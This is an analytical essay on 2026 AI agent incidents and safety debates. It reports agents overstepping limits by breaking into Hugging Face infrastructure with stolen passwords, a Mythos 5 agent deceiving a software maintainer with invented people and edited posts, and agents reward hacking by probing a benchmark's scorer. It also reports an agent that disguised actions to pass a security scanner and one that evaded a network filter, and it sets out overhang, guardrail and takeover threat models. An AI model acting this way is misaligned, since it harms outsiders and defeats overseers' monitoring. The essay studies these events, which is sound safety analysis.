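Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully. The agents' written reasoning was often blunt. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server, "not HF infra". Another called the attack malicious and refused to take part. A third decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen passwords. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack.

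### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in models from two companies. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. Between July 25 and 28, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions outside the test against real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
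|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions were part of a sustained attempt by one Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented people to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered taking a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called the episode its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

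AISI says the motive was to complete the challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to think that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. But agents also went beyond the task in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and it had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that the people were real. An agent that thought it was in a simulation would still have been deceptive, but its behaviour would be weaker evidence of how it treats people.

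Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. The name also fits Bostrom's older use of "genie".

### Which predictions gained support

Soares's first prediction, that ability at long tasks and persistence against obstacles would arrive together, was fairly accurate. The model that OpenAI built for long work got past restrictions that had stopped its predecessors, and the Mythos 5 agent treated a suspicious human as something to work around. But this was partly because developers wanted both traits, and OpenAI was training for persistence. In *Models Are Designed to Persist, Reason, and Coordinate*, Breunig (2026) complains that news reports exaggerated the agency of the models and hid the decisions of the people who trained and tested them.

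Christiano's prediction about reward has the most direct support. The Hugging Face agents cared more about passing than doing the task properly, and 97 of the 100 whose reasons were labelled wanted to know about the scorer. *The Hugging Face Incident*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the attack a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing goals based on success at its task. On that account, training for success teaches a model to want to finish its current task, repeat actions that worked before and gain generally useful abilities.

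Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own attempt but would help the others learn about the scorer, so they were not simply maximising their own scores. Several thought they had already spoiled their chances, and one reasoned that its own "utility" was "maybe already near zero" and that sacrifice was therefore rational. Others gave help that they knew could not benefit them. The agent that first suggested one of these experiments cancelled its own run because the risk to its task was too high. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had some training in working together, which might explain the helpfulness. If so, helping was one of the things that went along with reward in training. Christiano's prediction and Soares's tangle of goals both allow for this, so their views on this point are closer than their argument suggested.

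Christiano's other claim, that users can control an agent's goal through the prompt, proved only partly correct. ExploitGym's instructions explicitly required agents to use one particular weakness in the target program. The agents took on the task in the prompt but put enormous effort into escaping this restriction. If users can set an agent's goal but not the limits on how it pursues that goal, changing the prompt provides much less safety than Christiano's example implied.

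There is little sign so far that agents defend a goal against shutdown. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that the Hugging Face agents had no interest in their own survival apart from the task, and sees no evidence that they resisted being stopped. He wrote before the investigators published, but their findings mostly support his view. Agents accepted experiments that would end their runs permanently. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some reported that the passwords no longer worked, and one decided to wait until the service recovered. However, agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems after July 13, and 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes that no independent account of that intrusion exists.

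The critic who expected models to do long tasks without having lasting goals could still be right. OpenAI's long-running model did original mathematics, but nobody has shown that it pursued one aim across unrelated jobs, though this doesn't seem to have been tested carefully.

### Why persistence within a task is not a lasting goal

Suppose an assistant is so determined to hold a conference that it forges the treasurer's approval for the deposit, and the organiser then tells it to cancel everything. If it cancels the hall just as determinedly, its goal came from the instruction, but if it pretends to cancel and keeps the booking, it has a goal that outlasted the instruction. The forgery is alarming in both cases, but we can't tell from it which kind of assistant this is.

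The July incidents are mostly the same kind of evidence as the forged approval. All the Hugging Face agents that the investigators studied had tasks from the same benchmark, which is enough to explain their shared aim. Even the 66 that sought infrastructure or passwords could have done so only for that benchmark. A better test would be to give the same model unrelated tasks, or change its instructions halfway through, and check whether it still pursued any of the same things.

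In the 2023 discussion, one commenter compared some human goals to an apple pie business that forms when pies are profitable and dissolves when they are not. While it exists, the business works around late deliveries and broken ovens as persistently as any other. An agent's goals might likewise form and dissolve with each task. Soares's argument shows at most that an agent needs a stable target while it works on a task, which may take a few days.

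A model could also have a lasting tendency without a lasting target. For example, an agent that tries to get a passing score on every task, by whatever means, poses the same kind of danger each time even though its target changes. Christiano's prediction is closer to this than to a single plan for the world. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* considers a related possibility, in which an AI cares about different things in different circumstances, and describes extreme uncertainty about which goals training will produce. Such an AI could look like an obedient tool in every test and still have another goal that appears only in a situation nobody tested.

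A project can also outlast the agent that started it. Ten hours after one agent set up the main message board, it gave its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and more time left. The newer agent then directed hundreds of others. Later agents found the board and picked up the habits they saw there. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that this kind of coordination could give AIs a lasting foothold inside a company "even if models remain mostly myopic", where "myopic" means caring only about the present task.

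Wijk and colleagues did not study how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Answering those questions would distinguish a lasting goal from a persistent attempt to pass a test. The team had six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the attack.

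## Whether the gap bought safety time or stored up danger

In early 2023, ARC could safely ask GPT-4 to copy itself to new servers because the model was too clumsy to do it. By July 2026, hundreds of agents could break into Hugging Face while trying to pass a test. Some AI safety writers think the years in between were a lucky chance to prepare. Others think the delay made things worse, because models kept accumulating knowledge, all of which the first competent agents could use.

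### The overhang argument

*LLMs as a Planning Overhang* (2024) briefly states the second view. Developers built models that were getting good at planning and forecasting but did not pursue goals. Once someone builds an agent with goals of its own, it can ask these models for plans and will be much more likely to succeed. Earlier writers had hoped that the first such agents would be weak at everything, with about as much influence as an ordinary person who plans badly, so that people could learn from their mistakes. The name comes from "hardware overhang", an older worry that powerful computers would accumulate before anyone had the software to make dangerous use of them.

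The argument assumes that a new agent can use the stored knowledge. This has proved even easier than the post supposed, because developers trained the knowledgeable models themselves to act as agents. Such an agent does not need to consult a separate system.

It also assumes that models already had the knowledge before they got good at long tasks, which is only partly true. Models got much better at the hardest science questions in the same years that they improved at long tasks, partly through the same training. Much of the knowledge agents had in 2026 was therefore missing from 2023 models.

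The remaining assumption is that models gain agency quickly, through one advance or a few. If they gain it slowly, people can still encounter a series of weak agents before strong ones, even if the weak agents have broad knowledge.

### How cheaply agency could arrive

If someone could add agency to an existing model at low cost, it would arrive with little warning. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much developers can improve a model after its main training. They expressed each improvement as the increase in training computing power needed to match it. For example, if a model with a search tool does as well as one trained with five times the computing power, the tool counts as a fivefold increase.

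| Improvement | Worth at least | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | 20 times | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Having it reason step by step | 9 times | None | 10 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers to a mathematics problem | 26 times | 0.05% | 200 times |
| An agent scaffold, on programming puzzles | 10 times | None | 80 times |

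Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and they typically cost less than 1% of the original training. GPT-4's training took an estimated $50 million of computing power, so 1% would be $500,000, and some techniques cost closer to 0.01%, or $5,000. Far more people can afford these techniques than can afford to train a leading model, and a law that covers only very large training runs would not apply to them. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a "safety buffer", in which a developer restricts a model before it reaches the level considered dangerous, to leave room for later improvements.

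These figures are rough and are least informative about agents. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and a technique can look valuable only because extra training barely improves scores on a particular test. They could not calculate a figure for most agent tasks, because a model without tools cannot attempt them. The scaffold in the table was tested on short puzzles, which give errors little time to accumulate.

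Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder claim in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that models had abilities they could not use because they were "hobbled" in obvious ways, and he called removing these limits "unhobbling". GPT-4 could reason coherently for only hundreds of tokens, which he compared to a person thinking for a few minutes. At his rate of 100 tokens a minute, a 40-hour week of thought takes 240,000 tokens, and several months take millions. He thought a model that could reason for that long would be vastly more useful, even if it were no more intelligent per token. He wrote that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach it to plan and correct its errors.

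Aschenbrenner cited a METR result that is good evidence for some overhang. On METR's agent tasks, the GPT-4 base model succeeded 5% of the time, and the version OpenAI released after further training succeeded 20% of the time. Better training, tools and scaffolds later raised the rate to nearly 40%. All three figures come from the same base model, so most of the rise came from making better use of what it had already learned.

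But METR also put the time horizon of GPT-4o, a newer model, at under ten minutes, so these improvements still left models far from doing hours-long tasks reliably. Aschenbrenner was right that reinforcement learning would teach models to correct errors, but developers used much more of it than he had suggested might be enough. He had also said unhobbling might stall and leave people with "expert chatbots". Instead, models did learn to do long tasks, but only over several generations.

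### Christiano's case for building agents early

If unused ability is dangerous, one remedy is to use it up early, while models are still weak. Paul Christiano made a cautious version of this argument in 2023. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models, and he argued that if they spent only millions on agents, agents would stay weak and then improve very fast once companies invested heavily in them. He compared the neglected improvements to "dry tinder". Working on agents early would leave fewer easy improvements for later, when models would be more powerful.

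He also tried to put numbers on this. Suppose that better agents speed up AI progress by one day now, and that a share r of that day comes back later because the easy improvements have gone. If a later day is worth w times as much for safety as a day now, the trade is worth making when:

r × w > 1

Christiano guessed that r was about 0.5 and that a later day would be worth about twice as much as a day now for technical research, so the loss and gain would cancel out. He thought later days might be worth much more than that for policy, since governments respond to what AI can already do. If w is 4 and r is still 0.5, each day lost now adds later time worth two days now. But he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 reasonable for r, and at 0.1 a later day would have to be worth more than ten days now for the gain to exceed the loss. He tentatively guessed that progress on agents was good overall,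 but strongly discouraged people from speeding it up as a way to improve safety. His main purpose was to defend publishing the results of agent tests.

Christiano's other reason was that agents like AutoGPT worked in steps that people could read and judge. He thought such agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking. One reader who replied to his post, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model*, expected developers to rely instead on reinforcement learning across whole tasks in complicated environments.

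The reader was right about the training, and the agents of July 2026 engaged in serious reward hacking while still unreliable at much ordinary work. Christiano was also partly right, because those agents wrote down their reasons in plain language, which is how investigators learned why they had attacked Hugging Face.

The idea that the gap stored up danger also fits the events of 2023 poorly. Agents got plenty of attention that year, but they stayed weak mainly because their underlying models were weak.

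*LLMs as a Planning Overhang* suggests going further by speeding up agents while slowing down the models that plan and forecast. A commenter objected that this would also show everyone else how to build dangerous AI, and that we cannot expect them to stop when the careful people do. The objection is a serious problem for any plan to build something early and then pause.

### What people built during the gap

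Another commenter on the post took the opposite view from its author, saying that people were living in the "luckiest possible world" because they had powerful models that lacked the agency to threaten humanity. The commenter thought people could meet most of the demand for agents by building scaffolds around these models, and could avoid research into systems that pursue their own goals.

The broader argument that the gap helped safety is that it gave people time to study, test and regulate knowledgeable models while errors did little harm. A chatbot that ignored its instructions produced an embarrassing conversation, whereas an agent that does so may break into a company's computer systems.

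People did use some of the time. The UK government set up AISI in 2023, and AISI got access to models before their release, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes. Its testers also worked with developers on safeguards. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* (2025) reports that the testers once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safety rules on many subjects. They needed several hours with newer models, but they still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

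| What people built | Did it depend on the gap? |
|---|---|
| Tests of whether a model can copy itself and gain resources, from 2023 | Yes. Giving these tests to a capable agent could cause the accident they are meant to predict. |
| AISI, from 2023 | Partly. Fluent chatbots were reason enough to create it, but it could practise on weak agents before it met strong ones. |
| Hacking tests of increasing difficulty, from 2023 | Largely. Each level was informative because models still failed the next one. |
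| Safeguards against dangerous requests | Mostly not. They are needed whenever an operator can misuse a model's knowledge, with or without agency. |
| Safety buffers in company policies | Partly. A buffer is useful only while models are still below the dangerous level. |
| A joint UK and US test of the Chinese model Kimi K3, July 2026 | No. Agents were already capable, although AISI had learned how to test them on weaker ones. |

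Most of these depended more on time and on models being widely used than on models being bad at long tasks. The gap mattered mainly because it meant testers and tests were in place before there were agents strong enough to need them.

The lessons themselves were less durable. By its first trends report in December 2025, AISI had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the models it tested. About seven months later, a Mythos 5 agent in an AISI test tried to deceive a real software maintainer. The earlier finding may have been accurate for the models tested, but it was a poor guide to how more persistent models would behave.

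### Why steady gains can look sudden

Ordinary progress can produce a jump from failure to success, even though such a jump seems to support the overhang argument. Suppose a task has 32 dependent steps, and an agent completes each with probability q and cannot retry a failed step. Its chance of finishing the task is q³².

| Success per step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
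| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Someone who counts only finished runs will see almost no successes, then an occasional one, then success about half the time. Over the same period, the success rate on each step has risen by only eight percentage points. The rise in finished runs can therefore happen without any single advance releasing stored-up capability.

The arithmetic somewhat supports the case for safety time, because a tester who scores every step can see the rise coming. But it also shows that a safety buffer can be smaller than it looks. Davidson and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10% of the time. On a task with 32 equal steps, 10% success requires about 93% reliability per step and 50% success requires about 98%, and one new version of a model could make that improvement.

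### AISI's 32-step exercise

AISI's test The Last Ones has exactly this number of steps. It simulates an attack on a small company network with no active defenders, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) gave results for a newer version of the same model.

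| Model | Reported | Finished runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |

If all the steps were equally hard, Mythos Preview's reliability per step would have risen only from 96.3% to 98.4% while the number of runs it finished doubled. This fits steady gains, but it also fits the overhang argument, because Anthropic improved a model without releasing a new one. AISI warns that such improvements can meaningfully change its estimates.

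Ten runs is also a very small sample. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six successes with a rate of about 26% to 88%. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 2 successes in 10 for GPT-5.5, and the change from 2 to 3 could easily be chance.

The assumption of equal steps doesn't fit well either. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones that call for quite different skills. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, which would imply about two finished runs in ten if the steps were equal, but it finished none. Mythos Preview finished three runs in ten and averaged 22 steps, while the formula predicts about 18. We would expect both differences if some of the later steps are harder, though with so few runs either could be luck.

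Agents can also retry failed steps. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, and models were still making progress near that limit. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of completing a step on each try, and its budget allows five tries per step. It then has a 99% chance of completing each step and a 72% chance of finishing all 32. With only one try per step, its chance of finishing would be less than one in ten million. The rise in 2026 could therefore have come from better error recovery, greater accuracy or more knowledge about computer networks, and counts of finished runs can't distinguish these.

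To test the overhang argument, researchers would have to improve a model's agency while keeping its knowledge fixed. METR came close to this with GPT-4, but in AISI's comparisons everything changes at once.

### A test that AISI expected to last

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December 2026, AISI announced that two had. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

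Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several important limits on the result, including disabled safeguards, the absence of human defenders, and a configuration mistake that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The mistake makes it hard to know how far AISI's prediction was off. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed under the test conditions, so the difference between the models still needs an explanation.

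This is mixed evidence that the gap bought safety time. An institution created in 2023 detected the change and warned people, but the change still surprised it, even though it had tracked these abilities for more than three years and had scored individual steps as well as finished runs. Between November 2025 and February 2026, it had already cut its estimate of the doubling time for the length of hacking tasks that models could complete from eight months to 4.7, and the next models improved faster than that too.

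Defenders had not used all of their time either. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to update and monitor their systems, protect administrator accounts and disconnect equipment they could not secure. None of this advice was new, as he acknowledged, and organisations could have followed it in 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his warning that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

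Restricting the strongest models may also gain little time. In another 2026 comparison, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, got as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out less than seven months earlier. Anyone can download an open-weight model and apply the cheap improvements that Davidson and colleagues studied. Other open models were further behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 well below the most recent leading models.

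### Keeping the gap open on purpose

The gap of 2023 was an accident of how developers trained models. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes creating one deliberately by building a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world extremely well but have no goals in it.

Their design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses these theories to answer questions with probabilities. A language model learns to write what a person would probably write, including lies and excuses. The Scientist AI would instead try to explain why someone wrote a sentence. If asked about a company's claim that its product is safe, it should estimate the chance that the claim is true, not merely produce the kind of reply that companies give.

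A machine that only predicts can still influence events, for example when its election forecast changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that it answer as if it did not exist or could not affect the rest of the world. They would also keep its training objective independent of anything that happens after it answers, so that training does not reward it for making its predictions come true.

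The 2025 paper "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" claims that more computing power would make its proposed Scientist AI safer, because the training problem has a single correct solution and more computing brings the system closer to it. Agents may become less safe with more computing power, since a more capable agent is better at exploiting a badly stated goal. The claim about the Scientist AI depends on training working roughly as intended. A real system would have limited computing power and only approximate the ideal solution, and the paper is a research plan, with no finished system to test.

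Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for the system. Scientists could use it to generate hypotheses and choose experiments, researchers could use it to work out how to build smarter AI safely, and companies could use it as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if that probability was too high. For instance, it should stop the conference assistant from forging the treasurer's approval.

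According to the overhang argument, a Scientist AI would be the most dangerous store of knowledge yet. An agent or a human operator could ask it which action was most likely to achieve a goal, take that action and ask again. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a second copy of the system to withhold harmful answers, but this protects people only while the system's owners keep the check in place and nobody steals or copies the system without it.

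The other main objection is that customers want agents. Gwern argued in 2016 that competition would turn tools into agents. Aschenbrenner added that the change might be abrupt, because a company has to reorganise its work to benefit from a chatbot but could give an agent a job much as it would a new employee. Many companies might therefore wait for the agent and then adopt it quickly. Demand can be strong once agents work. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a large share of their computing power to keep their coding agents.

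The commenter who called this the luckiest possible world answered that people can decline to build things, noting that nobody has filled the world with human clones. But few people want a clone, while almost any business would like cheaper labor. The commenter also hoped that scaffolds would meet the demand without training models to pursue goals, but developers found that scaffolds were not enough and turned to reinforcement learning.

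The guardrail is the part of the plan that fits the market best, because a company could add it and keep selling agents. It would have to be fast, since a slow check removes much of the reason for using an agent. It would also have to work on agents that try to get around it, as an OpenAI model did when it disguised its actions to get past a security scanner, which was a simple guardrail of this kind. Bengio and colleagues hope that a system trained to explain deception would be much harder to fool, but no one will know until someone builds one and tests it against agents that try to fool it.

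## How the threat models changed

A guardrail needs a list of harms to block, and AI companies began publishing such lists in 2023. Each list rests on threat models, which are specific accounts of how an AI system could lead to serious harm and who or what would act. Early writers on AI risk mostly feared machines with goals of their own. Company and government documents named both the danger of people misusing a model's knowledge and the danger from agents from the start, even though models acquired the knowledge first. But companies took burdensome measures against the misuse of knowledge before they took them against the danger from agents.

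### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy six months after GPT-4 came out. Companies call such a policy a safety framework. It sets thresholds of dangerous ability and commits the company to certain precautions before it builds or releases a model that crosses them. Anthropic put its own Claude 2 at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous ability but add little real risk. A model would reach level 3 if it could do either of two things:

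- *Help someone cause a catastrophe.* Access to the model would have to raise the risk substantially above what search engines and textbooks already allow. By a catastrophe Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- *Show early signs of copying itself.* The model would have to reach a 50% success rate on a set of tasks that tested whether it could gather resources and survive with nobody trying to stop it.

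A model could meet the first condition with knowledge alone, because an operator would do the rest, but the second required agency. Anthropic also counted any ability that a developer could add for less than 1% of the cost of training, so a cheap scaffold that turned a chatbot into a working agent would count. Anthropic expected level 3 to become a real constraint "in the next year or two".

### What each threshold requires

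OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The International AI Safety Report, a research review that Bengio chairs for a group of governments, appeared in January 2025 and again in February 2026. The report sets no thresholds, so the table gives the risks it describes. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in February 2026.

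| Document | Threshold or risk | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Substantially raises the risk that someone causes a catastrophe | Knowledge |
| | Shows early signs of copying itself | Both |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Lets a person with basic training create a biological or similar threat | Knowledge |
| | Survives and copies itself online, or does AI research alone | Both |
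| OpenAI, April 2025 | Helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | Knowledge |
| | Plans and carries out new cyberattacks on well-defended targets, given only a goal | Both |
| International reports, 2025 and 2026 | Malicious use | Knowledge, or both in cyberattacks |
| | Loss of human control | Both |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Knowledge |
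| | Helps expert teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Knowledge |
| | Could sabotage the organisation that relies on it | Both |
| | Fully automates research, or dramatically speeds it up | Both for the first; knowledge and an operator may be enough for the second |

None of these thresholds depends on agency alone, since an agent that knows nothing about computer networks can't attack one. The table also shows no shift over time from thresholds based on knowledge to thresholds based on agency.

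OpenAI's April 2025 revision went the other way. It moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of subjects for further research in the same month that OpenAI released o3, whose time horizon METR put at two hours. OpenAI kept AI self-improvement among the dangers it tracked but stopped tracking persuasion, which needs a lot of knowledge and hardly any agency.

Anthropic's idea of a dangerous agent changed more than its idea of a dangerous user. In 2023, the dangerous agent was one that would copy itself across the internet. By October 2024, the policy listed both autonomous research and weapons as triggers for level 3, according to AGORA's summary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*. The 2026 version added sabotage by AI systems inside AI companies. Without needing to escape, such a system might interfere with how the company trains its successors or with the evidence the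 company uses to judge its safety. Anthropic thought this would take only a "moderate capacity" for autonomous work and subterfuge, because the company would already have given the system access.

### Biology in 2025

Anthropic first applied its level 3 protections in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Twenty months earlier, it had guessed that this would happen in a year or two. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the biology threshold, but it could no longer rule it out. The protections included stronger security against theft of the model, as well as classifiers, which are separate programs that look for dangerous requests and answers.

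OpenAI took a similar precaution that July when it released ChatGPT Agent and treated it as "High" in biology. OpenAI was concerned about what the system could tell a novice, and the agent's difficulty with drop-down menus did little to reduce that risk.

Both companies acted before anyone had shown that such models helped novices much in a laboratory. The precautions were still reasonable, because even the later laboratory trial with novices could not rule out a benefit large enough to matter.

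### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI then treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026, again as a precaution. On September 1, it said in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level, which in its framework means the model can attack well-defended systems without human help.

In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. In September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and sent a query to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI responded by stopping that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked this second pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the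 summer. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into real organisations during tests, suspended outside cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

These measures addressed a different threat from the classifiers of 2025. Classifiers are meant to stop customers from using a model to do harm. The agents that caused the pauses were being trained or tested inside the companies, with no such customer involved, and several were not yet on sale.

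Anthropic had meanwhile changed its position on pausing more than once. In 2023 it promised to stop training whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the February 2026 policy replaced that approach. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Nine months later it delayed training anyway. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

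He said no incident had prompted the delay, and his reasons covered both kinds of threat. The extra weeks were for protecting the model from theft and improving its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Citing AFP, Dima (2026) reports in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru AI* that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards.

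A third measure concerned AI that helps to build AI. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using it to work on future models, except for safety research. Amodei asked Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it, and that such rules favour companies with many lawyers. Events that autumn do support Anthropic's worry about pausing alone, because Google had released four frontier models since mid-October.

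### Research at twice the speed

The waiting period makes sense only if AI is already speeding up AI research. METR published the best outside evidence on this in November 2026. METR's team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

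Most of the help came from people using AI as an assistant rather than from agents doing research alone. Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, quotes an employee who said promising discoveries came from how easy it was to try ten ideas with Claude and see which worked. In that example, the person still decides which results matter, much as a criminal operator does. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of the research work from start to finish under human supervision.

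Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Such reports are unreliable, but even if they were accurate, the company would not necessarily move 12 times as fast. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and did not speed up the other half, the work as a whole would go about 1.8 times as fast.

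The figure of 1.9 is less certain than its interval suggests. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Ord also arrives at 1.4, but for a different reason. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a single jump in ability, and he thinks fitting a line to the scores makes that jump look like a faster trend. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It relied more on other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes could show other companies how to go faster. His full statement is in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

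The result mattered because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress, or two years of progress in one. In August Anthropic had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. On November 10 the company told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and that it has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to judge.

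A company can therefore reach a threshold called "automated R&D" while people still run the research. METR (2026) had raised this possibility in May, when it criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. A threat model that covers only fully autonomous AI researchers would miss this stage, just as one that covers only autonomous AI terrorists would miss a human terrorist who gets help from a chatbot.

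### Was misuse just easier to explain?

Biology may also have come first because written questions about viruses are easy to set and mark, and governments already understand the threat of bioterrorism. When Anthropic (2023) announced its policy, it illustrated misuse with terrorists and states making bioweapons but gave no example of a model acting on its own. It used the same illustration in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which explained the policy to the British government. Such wording can last because, as GovAI notes, safety frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

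Another reason for the precautions companies took in 2025 was that written biology tests are easy to run, and models' high scores on them made it hard to rule out the danger.

But Anthropic's 2023 policy does not fit this explanation well. It set a numerical pass mark for autonomy, 50% of a list of tasks, but none for biology. Anthropic was still working out the biology threat models with specialists and called the evaluations "fundamentally difficult". ARC had already run autonomy tests on GPT-4, which mostly failed them. So the autonomy threshold had no effect in 2023 mainly because the agents were bad, not because tests were lacking.

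The shift in focus to agents in 2026 is weaker evidence for the explanation from abilities than it seems. Agents had become far more capable, but they had also broken into a well-known company, which made the danger easy to explain to anyone. Most likely, each threshold took effect when models gained the relevant ability, and until then companies talked most about whichever danger was easiest to explain.

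### Writers who kept agents at the centre

Some authors never made misuse their main concern. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, implies that the builder's intentions don't matter. Carlsmith's 2021 argument and the AI 2027 scenario also depend on systems that pursue goals their developers did not choose. These writers were describing future systems, so a chatbot that could pass the bar exam but not finish an afternoon's work gave them little reason to change their threat model.

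METR's study mostly moved the danger earlier in the threat models. AI 2027 predicted that research would reach this speed in early 2027, a few months later than METR's estimate. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt admitted being seriously wrong about how much AI would speed up research in 2026. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, now puts the chance that a company builds superintelligence within a year at about one in three, and thinks AIs would then probably take over. The blogger thezvi found the study's results grim but unsurprising.

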